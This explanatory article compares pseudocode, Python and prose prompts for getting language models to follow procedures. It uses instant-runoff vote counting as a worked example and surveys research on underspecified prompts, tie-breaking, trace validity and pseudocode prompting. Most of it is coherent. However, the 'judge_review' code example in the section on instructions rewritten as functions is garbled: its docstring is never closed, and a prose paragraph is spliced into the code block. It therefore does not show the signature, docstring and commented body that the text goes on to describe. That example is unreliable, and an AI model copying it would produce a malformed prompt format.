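# Pseudocode and Code-Structured Prompts Compared with Prose Instructions

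## Ways to write a procedure for a language model

A language model is a program that continues text, and a prompt is the text a person gives it to continue, such as a question, instructions, data, or a combination of these. Often the person wants the model to carry out a procedure, or algorithm, which is a sequence of steps, with conditions and repetitions, that turns an input into an output. Counting votes and sorting customer complaints by fixed rules are both procedures. A prompt can describe a procedure in ordinary sentences, numbered steps, pseudocode (a half-formal notation used by programmers), or a working program. Since at least 2023, researchers have been testing whether the more code-like forms make models follow the intended procedure more reliably than prose does.

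The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs because chance plays a part in choosing each token (a word or piece of a word). *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible next token given the tokens so far. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. When it is near zero, the software almost always takes the most likely token, and repeated runs produce nearly the same answer.

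### One vote count in four forms

Take instant-runoff voting, the system by which Australians elect their House of Representatives. Each voter ranks the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest, transfer those ballots to the next choice marked on each, and count again, until someone has a majority. A prose prompt, one that states the task in ordinary sentences, might put it like this:

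> Count each ballot for its first choice. As long as no candidate has more than half of the ballots, eliminate the candidate with the fewest and transfer each of that candidate's ballots to its next remaining choice. Name the winner.

Numbered steps keep the sentences but make the order, and the jump back, explicit:

1. Count each ballot for its first choice.
2. If a candidate has more than half of the ballots, name that candidate the winner and stop.
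3. Otherwise eliminate the candidate with the fewest ballots.
4. Transfer each of those ballots to the next remaining candidate on it.
5. Go back to step 2.

Pseudocode borrows the look of a program. Indentation marks what belongs inside the repetition, and a few words such as "repeat" and "return" have a fixed meaning:

```
function count(ballots):
    remaining = all candidates
    repeat:
        give each ballot to its highest-ranked remaining candidate
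        if a candidate holds more than half of the ballots:
            return that candidate
        remove the candidate with the fewest ballots
```

Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting with Pseudo-Code Instructions*, define pseudocode as an informal set of code-like constructs that people find easy to interpret and that need not compile or run. No computer could run the lines above as they stand, because no programming language has a command for giving a ballot to a candidate. A Python version has to spell that out:

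```python
def count(ballots):
    remaining = list(ballots[0])      # every ballot ranks everybody
    while True:
        votes = {name: 0 for name in remaining}
        for ballot in ballots:
            top = next(name for name in ballot if name in remaining)
            votes[top] += 1
        leader = max(remaining, key=votes.get)
        if votes[leader] > len(ballots) / 2:
            return leader
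        remaining.remove(min(remaining, key=votes.get))
```

The Python version also specifies details that the other three leave out. For example, it breaks a tie for last place by the order of names on the first ballot.

A code-form prompt states the task as pseudocode or program code. Researchers draw the line between these prompts and prose in different places. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic procedures that begin with a function header, "function(x, y)", followed by numbered lines such as "Step 1: S_3 = S_1 + S_2". They call this a natural-language procedure, though many programmers would call it pseudocode.

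### Several procedures behind one prompt

A less careful writer might ask the model to eliminate the weakest candidate each round until someone has a majority. That instruction fits both instant-runoff voting and Coombs' method, which removes the candidate the most voters ranked last. A prompt that asks only for the winner of a ranked ballot fits even more procedures, including the contingent vote, which eliminates everyone but the top two candidates at once. A careless reader might even report the candidate with the most first choices.

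Nine ballots are enough to distinguish most of these. Four voters rank Adams first, then Baker, then Clark. Three rank Clark, Baker, Adams, and two rank Baker, Clark, Adams.

| Procedure | What happens | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | Baker goes out with 2 first choices; both ballots pass to Clark, who leads Adams 5 to 4 | Clark |
| Contingent vote | Only Adams and Clark stay in; Clark leads 5 to 4 | Clark |
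| Coombs' method | Adams goes out with 5 last places; four ballots pass to Baker, who leads Clark 6 to 3 | Baker |
| First choices only | Adams has 4, Clark 3, Baker 2 | Adams |

Procedures with the same name can differ. Maine uses ranked-choice voting, the usual American term for instant runoff. Under the Maine Legislature's *Determination of winner in election for an office elected by ranked-choice voting*, if no candidate has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate candidates until two remain, even if one already has more than half of the ballots before then. With fully ranked ballots, this never changes the winner, because a candidate who holds more than half of the ballots keeps them, but it does change the written record of the count.

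Richter and Papadakis (2026) formalize the same idea for programming tasks in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. A task description has a set of feasible interpretations, each a program, and one of these is the program the writer wants. One of their examples asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept returning the largest number, whole or decimal, but the tests accepted only the largest whole number.

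An idealised formula turns this into arithmetic. Let *a* stand for any procedure that the prompt might mean. Then

P(answer | prompt, input) = Σₐ P(a | prompt) × P(answer | a, input)

The probability of a given answer is the sum, over all procedures, of the probability that the model settles on a procedure times the probability that its attempt to carry out that procedure ends in that answer. If a model settles on instant-runoff counting in 70% of runs and executes it correctly in 90% of those, it reaches the right answer this way in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of runs. The total is higher if another procedure or a faulty execution sometimes happens to give the right answer.

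Such coincidences can raise accuracy substantially. Suppose the model performs a contingent vote in another 10% of runs and reports the first-choice leader in the remaining 20%, again executing correctly nine times in ten. The contingent vote also elects Clark on the nine ballots above, so accuracy rises to 63 + 9 = 72%. Correctly reporting the first-choice leader adds nothing because the leader is not Clark, though an error may produce Clark.

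The formula is simplified in two ways: the ballots can affect the model's execution but not its choice of procedure, and the prompt's wording can affect that choice but not the execution. The second simplification is more worrying when comparing prompt forms, because pseudocode might help a model keep the tallies straight without changing how it interprets the task. If a code-form prompt scores higher than a prose prompt, the gain could come from a better choice of procedure or from better execution.

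The model also need not contain anything that corresponds to *a*. The sum is just a way to describe its behaviour. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A model asked to think of an object does not pick one and stick to it. It generates each reply to fit the earlier ones, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, it sometimes names a different object. They take no position on whether the network represents the possible objects in any form. Similarly, a model counting votes may not be committed to any particular method until it writes "Baker is eliminated", which rules out Coombs' method for the rest of the run.

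Evidence from small, purpose-built models better supports the idea of distinct procedures. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers (the standard architecture of language models) on simple tasks such as guessing the next ball drawn from an urn. Without looking at the models' weights, they could predict the outputs almost perfectly as a weighted average of two strategies, one that assumes a task seen in training and one that allows for any task of the same kind. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that four algorithms characterise a transformer's behaviour well on a sequence-prediction task. In both cases, though, the researchers built the tasks and could write down the possible strategies in closed form. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that pretrained language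 models doing ordinary arithmetic use sets of heuristics instead of one robust algorithm. Sorting errors is probably the safest use of the sum.

### Choosing a procedure and executing it

If a model names Baker as the winner on the nine ballots, it may have carried out Coombs' method correctly, or it may have attempted instant runoff and miscounted the first choices. In the second case, the miscount eliminates Clark, whose three ballots then pass to Baker and put him ahead of Adams by 5 to 4. Using Coombs' method is a wrong choice of procedure, which a prompt can prevent by ruling that method out. The miscount is an execution error, a mistake in carrying out a step that the procedure states unambiguously, so clarifying the procedure may not prevent it. With the figures used earlier, increasing how often the model attempts the intended procedure from 70% to 95% raises accuracy from 63% to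 85.5%, while perfect execution alone raises it only to 70%.

An interpreter runs a program exactly as its language defines, so a Python interpreter given the program above will return Clark as the winner every time. A language model given the same program without an interpreter has to work out the result by generating text, which is called simulated execution. The model samples every tally from a probability distribution. In one experiment, Panda and colleagues used a deterministic executor to parse each arithmetic procedure and compute the reference values, and had 15 models work out the values in text. The models' accuracy fell as the procedures grew longer.

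A model can also write a program for an interpreter to run. The interpreter then does the arithmetic, but the model still chooses the procedure. If it wrongly chooses Coombs' method, even a faultless program will return Baker as the winner.

### What accuracy, traces and repeated runs show

Most studies report final-answer accuracy, the share of outputs that match a reference answer. It is easy to compute and measures what users usually care about, but it is weak evidence that a model followed the stated procedure, because different procedures often give the same answer. With three candidates and no ties, instant runoff and the contingent vote always elect the same person, so a test made up only of three-candidate elections could never show which method a model used. With four candidates, the two methods can elect different people. Suppose Adams, Baker, Clark and Davis have 7, 5, 4 and 3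 first choices, Davis's voters rank Clark second, and everyone who doesn't rank Adams first ranks Adams last. Instant runoff then elects Clark, while the contingent vote elects Baker.

Real elections are an even easier test. In Australia's 1972 federal election, the candidate who led the first count won in 111 of 125 seats, so a model that ignored every transfer and named the leader would have been right 89% of the time.

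Trace agreement is a stricter test. It compares a trace, the written record of an execution's intermediate steps and values, with what the procedure prescribes. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) did this for A*, a path-finding algorithm. Its validator goes through a model's output in order, flags any step that the maze or the algorithm forbids, and then checks that the steps lead to the path the model gives as its answer. Panda and colleagues used a cruder measure, checking whether the output contains as many steps as the procedure. Both methods require a trace, but one model they tested, OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, often gave its answer at the start without writing out the steps.

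*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly that a model can give a correct answer with a derivation, or trace, that does not support it. The team trained small models of 124 million parameters on synthetic school-mathematics problems for which a program can identify exactly which quantities each step should use. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces had correct syntax and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. Other models, trained on traces copied from unrelated problems, produced no valid traces but still correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range, mostly short ones. These models are tiny next to commercial ones and their training was unusual, so the percentages should not be applied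 to commercial models.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates validity, whether the written steps in a trace are sound, from faithfulness, whether they reflect what the model relied on internally. A checker has only the text, so it can't test faithfulness directly. Valid steps can also depart from the given procedure. For example, a Maine-style count that continues past a majority is valid and elects the right person, but it doesn't follow an instruction to stop at a majority.

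The remaining measure is consistency over repeated runs. When runs disagree, the choice of procedure or its execution is unsettled. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), models could often guess requirements that a prompt had left out, but did so inconsistently. Agreement shows much less, because a model may make the same wrong choice every time. Richter and Papadakis drew ten programs per task from each of three models, for short Python tasks whose descriptions had been deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. All ten programs behaved identically on the tests for between 50% and 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of defect. For between 23% and 55% of the tasks, all ten behaved identically and were wrong, compared with roughly one in ten with the original descriptions. Calling some of these programs wrong is a little harsh, because the tests check for an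 intention that the altered description no longer states. Agreement also depends partly on the temperature. For GPT-4.1-mini on the original tasks, lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 raised the share of unanimous wrong answers from 11.1% to 15.1%.

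## What pseudocode leaves undecided

Anyone who applies the vote-count pseudocode to real ballots soon reaches an open choice, a decision that the procedure requires but does not settle. Two candidates may tie for last place, or officials may eliminate the only candidate a voter ranked. Prose has the same gaps, but they may be easier to miss in pseudocode because it looks like a program, and a program that runs always does something definite.

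Most of the choices that pseudocode leaves open fall into four kinds. An undefined step is an operation that the procedure names but never explains, such as `is_relevant(text)`. A missing tie rule leaves no way to choose between items that qualify equally. Hidden state is information, such as a running count, that the procedure depends on without specifying how to store or update it. Unstated conventions are those the author takes for granted, such as whether the first item in a list is number 0 or number 1. A faulty procedure is a different problem because it settles the choice, but wrongly.

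### A tie for last place

Suppose ten people vote. Four name only A, three rank B, C, A, and three rank C, B, A. No candidate has more than five first choices, so the next instruction is to remove the candidate with the fewest ballots, but B and C are tied with three each.

| Who goes out | Next count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| B | C 6, A 4 | C |
| C | B 6, A 4 | B |
| B and C together | A 10 | A |

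Any of the three candidates can win, depending on a rule that nobody wrote down. That rule can't be derived from the votes. Swapping the names B and C leaves the set of ballots unchanged, so a rule that uses only the votes and treats candidates alike must treat B and C alike. It can draw lots or remove both. To choose one of them without using chance, it needs information other than the votes, such as alphabetical order.

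In Python, something will happen whether or not the programmer thought about ties. The earlier program assumed that every ballot ranks everybody. This one also accepts short ballots:

```python
def count(ballots):
    removed = set()
    while True:
        votes = {name: 0 for ballot in ballots
                 for name in ballot if name not in removed}
        for ballot in ballots:
            left = [name for name in ballot if name not in removed]
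            if left:
                votes[left[0]] += 1
        leader = max(votes, key=votes.get)
        if votes[leader] > len(ballots) / 2:
            return leader
        removed.add(min(votes, key=votes.get))
```

The tallies are in a dictionary, which stores each one under a key, the candidate's name. Python dictionaries keep their keys in the order they were first inserted, and `min` returns the first of several equally small items. If the ballots for B lie above the ballots for C, the program removes B, and C wins. Moving a single C ballot to the top of the pile makes the program remove C instead, so B wins.

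The program is unambiguous, but that isn't evidence that its author chose this rule or would defend it. To execute the program correctly, a model that receives it as a prompt has to work out which name went into the dictionary first. If the model removes the other candidate, it has made an execution error, even though the author might not care.

Researchers can make the same mistake when they analyse results. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) describes a test on 50 school-mathematics problems in which a selection rule based on four samples per problem kept 30 answers, all of them correct. The cut-off fell inside a group of eight tied answers, so which of the eight were kept depended on their order in the stored file. Other orders give accuracies from 96.7% (one wrong answer) to 100%, with an average of 99.17%.

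How ties are broken often has little effect on a ranking as a whole. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), an assessment tool could give several households the same score, so the researchers broke the ties at random ten times for each tool. Every pair of resulting rankings had a rank correlation above 0.98, where 1 means identical order. But when there is help for only one of two tied households, the tie-break decides which one gets it.

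### Exhausted ballots and other hidden state

In a second election, nine people each name one candidate and no second choice. A has four ballots, C three and B two. No one has more than half, so B is eliminated, and B's two ballots can't be transferred to another candidate.

The next instruction is to check whether a candidate holds "more than half of the ballots". A has 4 of the 9 original ballots (44%), but 4 of the 7 that still count for someone (57%). If the denominator is 7, A has won. If it is 9, C is eliminated and A, the only candidate left, still has 44%. A reader who follows the pseudocode literally then eliminates A too, leaving no candidates.

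The Python program does this. It uses `len(ballots)`, which is always 9, and crashes on the fourth pass because it looks for the largest item in an empty dictionary. Replacing `len(ballots)` with `sum(votes.values())` gives the live total and elects A on the second pass. Most people would elect A anyway, which is probably why the gap is easy to overlook. The denominator can never change the winner under a rule that the last remaining candidate wins, for the same reason that Maine's longer count never does, but without such a rule it determines whether anyone wins.

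The number of live ballots is hidden state. On one reading the procedure needs it at every round, but no line stores or updates it. Hidden state also turns up in ordinary office instructions:

```
for each message from the customer:
    if the customer has complained three times:
        escalate(message)
```

Suppose a customer sends six messages, all complaints. If the count restarts after each escalation, the third and sixth messages go to a manager. If the count keeps running and "three times" means at least three, the last four do. If "three times" means exactly three, only the third does.

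A program would keep the count in a variable, but a language model that doesn't write the count down has to work it out again from the messages each time. An agent (a model that acts by calling software tools) can make a similar mistake by reusing an argument that a later step has made out of date.

### Conventions, and how the choices multiply

The result of "for i from 1 to 5, add scores[i] to the total" depends on whether list positions start at 0 or 1 and whether the range includes 5. For the scores 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the total is 150 if positions start at 1 and the range includes 5, but 100 if the range leaves 5 out. A reader used to Python, where positions start at 0 and ranges leave out their endpoint, would skip the first score and get 140. If positions start at 0 and the range includes 5, the loop would try to read a sixth score that doesn't exist.

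Rounding is another example. Many schools teach that 2.5 rounds to 3, but `round(2.5)` in Python gives 2 because Python rounds halves to the nearest even number. When Python-like pseudocode includes `round(x)`, it's unclear which rule applies.

These choices combine. In the vote count, suppose a tie for last place can be settled by a fixed order of names, by lot, or by removing everyone tied. Exhausted ballots can also be handled in three ways: the count can use only live ballots, use all ballots and elect the last candidate left, or use all ballots and elect nobody unless someone reaches a majority. A ballot that ranks two candidates equal first can be void or count half for each. A ballot that marks a first and a third choice but no second can move up its third choice or stop there. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 procedures, all of which fit the same seven lines of pseudocode. The first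 two ways of handling exhausted ballots always elect the same person, so a test that looks only at winners can distinguish at most 24 procedures.

The count is a minimum, since there are other tie rules, and some need rules of their own. Removing everyone tied, for instance, requires another rule for when all the remaining candidates are tied. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) lists the possible tie rules for a two-stage vote among language models, first within clusters of models and then between clusters. It gives eight for the first stage and six for the second, or 48 pairs. It also warns against reading much into the success of any one fixed rule. Alphabetical order, for example, will score above or below a random pick depending on which answers it favours.

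An undefined step can allow far more procedures than this. If `is_relevant` must return yes or no for each of 20 texts, there are 2²⁰ possible sets of answers, a little over a million. Nearly all are absurd, but if three of the texts are borderline, eight sensible sets remain.

### Steps that resist definition

Some undefined steps take only a line to define. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to remove "duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, one programmer keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 5. An author who knows which result they want has little reason not to specify it.

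Sentiment, relevance and tone are hard to define in exact rules. Mishra and colleagues usually left helpers such as `sentiment_is_positive` undefined, and it's hard to see what a useful definition would have been. A rule that counts words like "good" and "awful" would misjudge "not as good as I'd hoped". A definition in words tends to leave another term undefined, as "relevant means useful to the reader" does with "useful". People use a language model for these steps because they need its judgement. If they could write exact rules, they could use an ordinary program instead.

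But nobody can check such a step against the procedure. If the model labels a text relevant and the author disagrees, the model has not made an execution error, because the procedure sets no standard for relevance. The model therefore chooses part of the procedure as well as executing it. The judgement can also change without notice when a company updates its model, and an author who had a particular threshold in mind may not find out that the model applies a different one.

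On balance, it seems right to leave the judgement open but set rules for how the model makes and reports it. The author can list the permitted answers, say what to do with neutral or borderline texts, and specify whether the model may consider anything beyond the text. An instruction like "return yes or no, and if in doubt return yes" prevents a "maybe" from reaching a step that can't handle one and makes clear that the author prefers a wrong yes to a wrong no, though it doesn't define relevance.

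### What happens when a prompt leaves something out

*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu et al., 2025) examines whether students' prompts fail because they lack information or because they lack the right technical words. It analyses 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had completed one programming course. The students saw a function's name, its inputs and a few test cases, then wrote a description of the function. An OpenAI model tried to write the function from that description without seeing the tests. Students could revise their description and try again.

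One function adds up a grocery bill with sales tax. A student told the model to multiply each price by its quantity, add the results and apply the tax. This gave 14.43 × 1.07 = 15.4401 for the first test case, but the expected answer was 15.44, so the program failed. On the second attempt the student asked the model to "shorten" the result to two decimal places, and the program passed. That instruction still doesn't specify whether to round or cut off the extra digits, and both methods give the same result on every test shown.

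Experienced teachers listed the clues, or pieces of information, that each task needed (eight for the grocery bill) and marked which ones appeared in 290 sequences of attempts. Students' last prompts succeeded 90% of the time when they contained every clue and 29% of the time when at least one was missing. Newer models showed the same pattern. A GPT-4o model succeeded on 86% of complete prompts and 46% of incomplete ones, while the small Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 50% and 14%. The stronger model evidently supplies more of the missing information, but it still failed on more than half of the incomplete prompts.

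Wording mattered much less. The researchers replaced the words that students used for 12 programming concepts with alternatives. Replacing an odd term with the standard one brought no reliable improvement. Some replacements of standard terms did harm, notably "print" or "display" in place of "return", but those words describe a different operation.

The gap between 90% and 29% probably overstates the effect of the missing clue, because the teachers compiled the clues partly by looking at what successful prompts contained, and a student who forgets a clue may also describe the rest badly. But the students' revisions also suggest that missing information matters. Students escaped from a loop of repeated failures in 44 sequences, 33 times by adding a clue or more detail and only 7 times by making a trivial edit.

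*What Prompts Don't Say* measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt omits. The study used 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), and tested prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, but in 41.1% of cases the models still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for formatting requirements, at 70.7%, and lowest for conditional ones, at 22.9%. This is a problem for procedures, because rules for ties and exhausted ballots are conditional, applying only when those cases arise.

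Unstated requirements were also less stable. When the researchers moved a prompt to a newer version of the same model, 5.9% of the unstated requirements became more than 20% less likely to be met, nearly twice the share for stated ones. A prompt that works because the model happens to follow an unstated rule may therefore stop working after an update.

How much an omission reduces correctness depends on what else is in the prompt. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) removed one explicit constraint, such as a limit or an ordering rule, from programming tasks and gave the result to ten models. The share of tasks solved fell by an average of 11.8 points on HumanEval, a set of short task descriptions, but by only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench, whose tasks also include worked examples, value ranges and format rules. An example can supply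 the missing detail. One HumanEval task lost the instruction to insert a number "between every two consecutive elements" of a list and kept only the instruction to insert it into the list, but an example still showed 1, 2, 3 turning into 1, 4, 2, 4, 3.

The contrast between the two benchmarks is partly due to LiveCodeBench being harder. Several of the weaker models solved under 15% of its tasks to begin with, so their scores could not fall far. GPT-5-mini, which solved about half, lost 4.0 points on LiveCodeBench and 9.7 on HumanEval. Those losses are 8% and 10% of the tasks it had originally solved, a much smaller difference. For Claude Sonnet 4, the contrast remains large, at 3% and 10%.

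The near-zero average on LiveCodeBench also masks both losses and gains, since removing a constraint broke about 39 solutions per model and fixed about 29. In one case, deleting the upper limit on road lengths led a model to the correct formula, and the researchers think the limit had led it to a wrong one. They may be right, but each model answered each prompt only once, and almost any edit to a prompt will turn some wrong answers into right ones.

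Yang, Hu and colleagues rewrote requirements so that they had more than one plausible meaning. Across six models, the share of programs passing the original tests fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points. The largest drops were on tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, where GPT-4 lost about 29 points under each of the four kinds of ambiguity, while no other model lost much more than 10. Because GPT-4's loss was so uniform, it looks more like a quirk of the set-up than a particular weakness in handling ambiguity.

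Their repeated runs are more informative. On the HumanEval tasks, ambiguity doubled the share of pairs of GPT-4 programs that disagreed on at least one test, from 14% to 28%. Nearly three quarters of the pairs still agreed on every test, which fits Richter and Papadakis's finding that models often read a defective description the same way in every run.

### How models choose between equal options

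Experiments on preferences and tool choice are more relevant to ties, although they don't use pseudocode. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) asked four models questions about people's rankings of items. Some questions could not be answered from the rankings, and the models did far worse on these than on the answerable ones, scoring close to zero in several settings.

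In one task, models had to say which of two bundles a person would prefer. The person had ranked only single items, and neither bundle was better item for item. The models almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it held only that item and the other held 20. Choosing that way is a possible rule, but nobody had stated it, and only a few responses flagged it as an assumption. Counting those few as correct left the gap essentially unchanged.

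When options are equal, models often choose by position. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports trials in which models chose between two neutral tool descriptions. The OpenAI and DeepSeek models picked the first in 80% to 97% of trials, while Claude picked it in 21%. With identical descriptions, one small OpenAI model showed a 72-point gap between first and second place, which vanished when only one tool could do the job. So the models used position to break ties, but different models favored opposite positions. An author who tests a prompt on only one model may never notice that it lacks a rule for breaking ties.

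Small changes in wording can also alter the rule a model uses when its instructions leave a choice open. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) suggests that asking which item a model would "select first", instead of which it prefers, may strengthen a bias towards names earlier in the alphabet. If that carries over to procedures, a model could choose different items in prose and pseudocode versions that leave the same choice open. A comparison of the two forms would then partly measure how well the model's defaults happened to suit the task.

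### Closing the gaps, and what it costs

For the vote count, a few extra words go a long way:

```
function count(ballots):
    remaining = all candidates
    repeat:
        live = ballots that rank at least one remaining candidate
        give each live ballot to its highest-ranked remaining candidate
        write down the tallies and the number of live ballots
        if a candidate holds more than half of the live ballots:
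            return that candidate
        remove the candidate with the fewest ballots
            (in a tie, the one whose name comes last in the alphabet)
```

This version elects B in the first election and A in the second. The tie rule is arbitrary, and anyone can now see that. Drawing lots would be fairer, but a model is poorly suited to doing it. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that models choose unevenly among software services that do the same thing, and that rewording the instructions changes which services they favour without removing the bias. The prompt's writer can draw lots beforehand and put the resulting order of names in the prompt.

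Defining every helper and special case makes the prompt longer, and models follow long lists of requirements less reliably. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, models met 98.7% of requirements when each was given alone. With 19 in one prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. Some of the requirements conflicted, but compliance with others also dropped sharply without any obvious conflict. An automatic search for the requirements worth stating raised performance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. For a procedure, it makes sense to leave out what models do by default and specify the branches that change the result.

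Writing down the state after each step makes the output longer, and a wrong tally can carry over into later rounds. The main benefit is that a person can see where a count went wrong. If the output includes "A 4, C 3, live ballots 7", someone who disputes the majority can point to the number they think is wrong.

Test cases are easy to write if the author already knows the answers, and they work even when the author can't put the rule into words. But they settle only the cases they cover. If the prompt states that B should win the first election, the model can infer that C is eliminated, but not whether this is because C comes later in the alphabet or because C was chosen by lot. Two or three examples with the names in different orders would narrow down the rule. A prompt may also fit only its examples. Some students in Lucchetti and colleagues' study succeeded without all the clues because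 they had written the expected answers into the prompt, which would not work for new inputs.

Models are not good at spotting their own assumptions, which limits what seems the easiest remedy, asking the model to list them. When Yang and colleagues asked models whether requirements were ambiguous, only about half of those flagged really were. Half of all the requirements tested were ambiguous, so a model could do as well by flagging everything, and Claude 3.5 nearly did. Hosseini and colleagues found that adding "not enough information" as a multiple-choice option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise unanswerable questions about incomplete rankings, but made Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose that option for answerable ones too. The prompt's author therefore has to read through false alarms, which may be worthwhile for a short procedure because the author can usually tell in seconds whether a listed assumption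 matters.

The alternative is to run the prompt several times and look for disagreement. Richter and Papadakis calculate that if *k* independent runs all give the same behaviour, then with 95% confidence the chance that the next run behaves differently is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*). This bound is 26% for ten runs. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 runs, which they estimate would cost over $391 for 378 small programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten runs.

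They also simulated a conversation in which GPT-4.1-mini asked a clarifying question whenever its programs disagreed, and a second model, which knew the intended program, answered. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on the ambiguous descriptions rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below the 75.8% it reached on the original ones. For 23% of the tasks, the first batch of programs all gave the same wrong answer, so the model never asked a question. When it did ask, it could ask only about differences among its own programs, so if all of them had removed B, it would not have asked about ties.

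## Comparisons of code-form and prose prompts on language tasks

A model might respond better to pseudocode than to prose even when the pseudocode leaves as many choices open. Mishra and colleagues presented the first broad test of that idea at a conference in December 2023. They rewrote the instructions for 132 language tasks as pseudocode, gave both versions to four small models, and got better results from the pseudocode on most measures. The result is limited as evidence about following procedures because most of the tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, involve hardly any algorithm. The models also did so badly with prose that some of the gain probably came from getting them to answer at all.

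### Instructions rewritten as functions

The tasks came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of 1,616 language tasks with written instructions and reference answers. The selected tasks covered 28 categories, from irony detection to paraphrasing, and the team tested 1,000 instances of each task. The pseudocode uses Python's syntax, and the researchers say they added no steps to the original instructions.

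This is a prompt on the same plan for an invented task:

```
def judge_review(review: str) -> str:
    """Decide whether a film review recommends the film.
    Return "yes" if it does and "no" if it does not.

A code-form prompt can present a language task as a function. For example, a prompt for classifying film reviews can define a function that takes the text of a review as a string, calls `recommends_film(review)`, and returns "yes" if the reviewer recommends the film and "no" otherwise. The docstring describes the input and output, and the body contains the decision rule. A prose prompt can give the same instruction in one sentence: "Read the review and answer 'yes' if the reviewer recommends the film, or 'no' otherwise."

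>>> judge_review("Two hours I would gladly spend again.")
```

The top line is the function's signature, which names the function, its input and the type of its output. The text between triple quotation marks is the docstring, a plain-language explanation that often paraphrases the original instructions. The body gives the steps, with comments after a # sign, and usually calls undefined helper functions such as `recommends_film`. The last line calls the function on one review, and the model has to continue the text with the result.

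The team tested BLOOM models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and CodeGen models with 2 and 6 billion. Both families were trained on text and code, but CodeGen had extra training on Python. None of the four models had instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses. Without it, a model tends to continue a prompt instead of following the instructions in it. The team avoided instruction-tuned models because most of them had either been trained on these tasks or could not process code properly.

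The team used greedy decoding, equivalent to a temperature of zero, so each prompt had one fixed answer. Before scoring, their software kept only the first line of the output, converted it to lowercase and removed punctuation.

### Large gains from a low base

The table gives the scores for pseudocode first and prose second.

| Model | Classification (weighted F1) | Question answering (ROUGE-L) | All tasks (ROUGE-L) |
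|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2B | 0.354 / 0.239 | 0.175 / 0.154 | 0.330 / 0.265 |
| CodeGen 6B | 0.375 / 0.215 | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.354 / 0.257 |
| BLOOM 3B | 0.288 / 0.214 | 0.147 / 0.159 | 0.279 / 0.250 |
| BLOOM 7B | 0.285 / 0.203 | 0.150 / 0.156 | 0.297 / 0.247 |

Pseudocode prompts raised weighted F1 by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, and raised ROUGE-L across all tasks by 12% to 38% relative to prose prompts. F1 combines the share of the model's uses of a label that were correct with the share of texts deserving that label that received it. Weighted F1 averages the labels' F1 scores in proportion to how common each label is. ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the output in the same order.

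Those are large improvements, but the scores are still poor. Suppose 60% of a set of reviews are positive. A program that always answers "positive" gets an F1 of 0.75 on that label and 0 on the other, for a weighted F1 of 0.45. On the tasks in this study, always giving the most common label scores 0.362. Only one of the eight combinations of model and prompt beat that, by 0.013. On micro F1, which pools all the answers and is close to plain accuracy, always giving the most common label scores 0.509, while the best prompt scores 0.443.

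These models did much worse than the constant answer, especially with prose prompts. On macro F1, which counts every label equally, the constant answer scores 0.296, while CodeGen 6B with prose prompts scored 0.052. A model that misjudged reviews but still gave valid labels would be unlikely to score that low. Most likely, CodeGen 6B often wrote something that wasn't a label, such as a further sentence of instructions.

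With prose prompts, classification scores fell slightly as the models got larger, in both families. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a larger model without instruction tuning may be more inclined to continue the prompt instead of answering it. Pseudocode makes this less likely. In Python documentation, a function call like the one on the prompt's last line normally comes just before a short value, so a model trained on a lot of Python will tend to write a short value next.

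The team could have avoided the problem by choosing the permitted label to which the model gave the highest probability. They let the models write freely instead because many labels are longer than one token. This makes the test more realistic, but a failure to produce a label counts the same as a wrong judgement.

### Taking the prompt apart

The team also tested partial prompts. These are the weighted F1 scores for classification with the larger model of each family:

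| Prompt | CodeGen 6B | BLOOM 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full pseudocode | 0.375 | 0.285 |
| Pseudocode without docstring and comments | 0.348 | 0.247 |
| Prose plus the docstring and comments | 0.254 | 0.233 |
| Prose | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Function signature only | 0.109 | 0.027 |
| Two examples, as calls to a function with a descriptive name | 0.269 | 0.221 |
| Two examples, as calls to a function named `func` | 0.215 | 0.178 |
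| Two examples in prose, no instructions | 0.001 | 0.009 |

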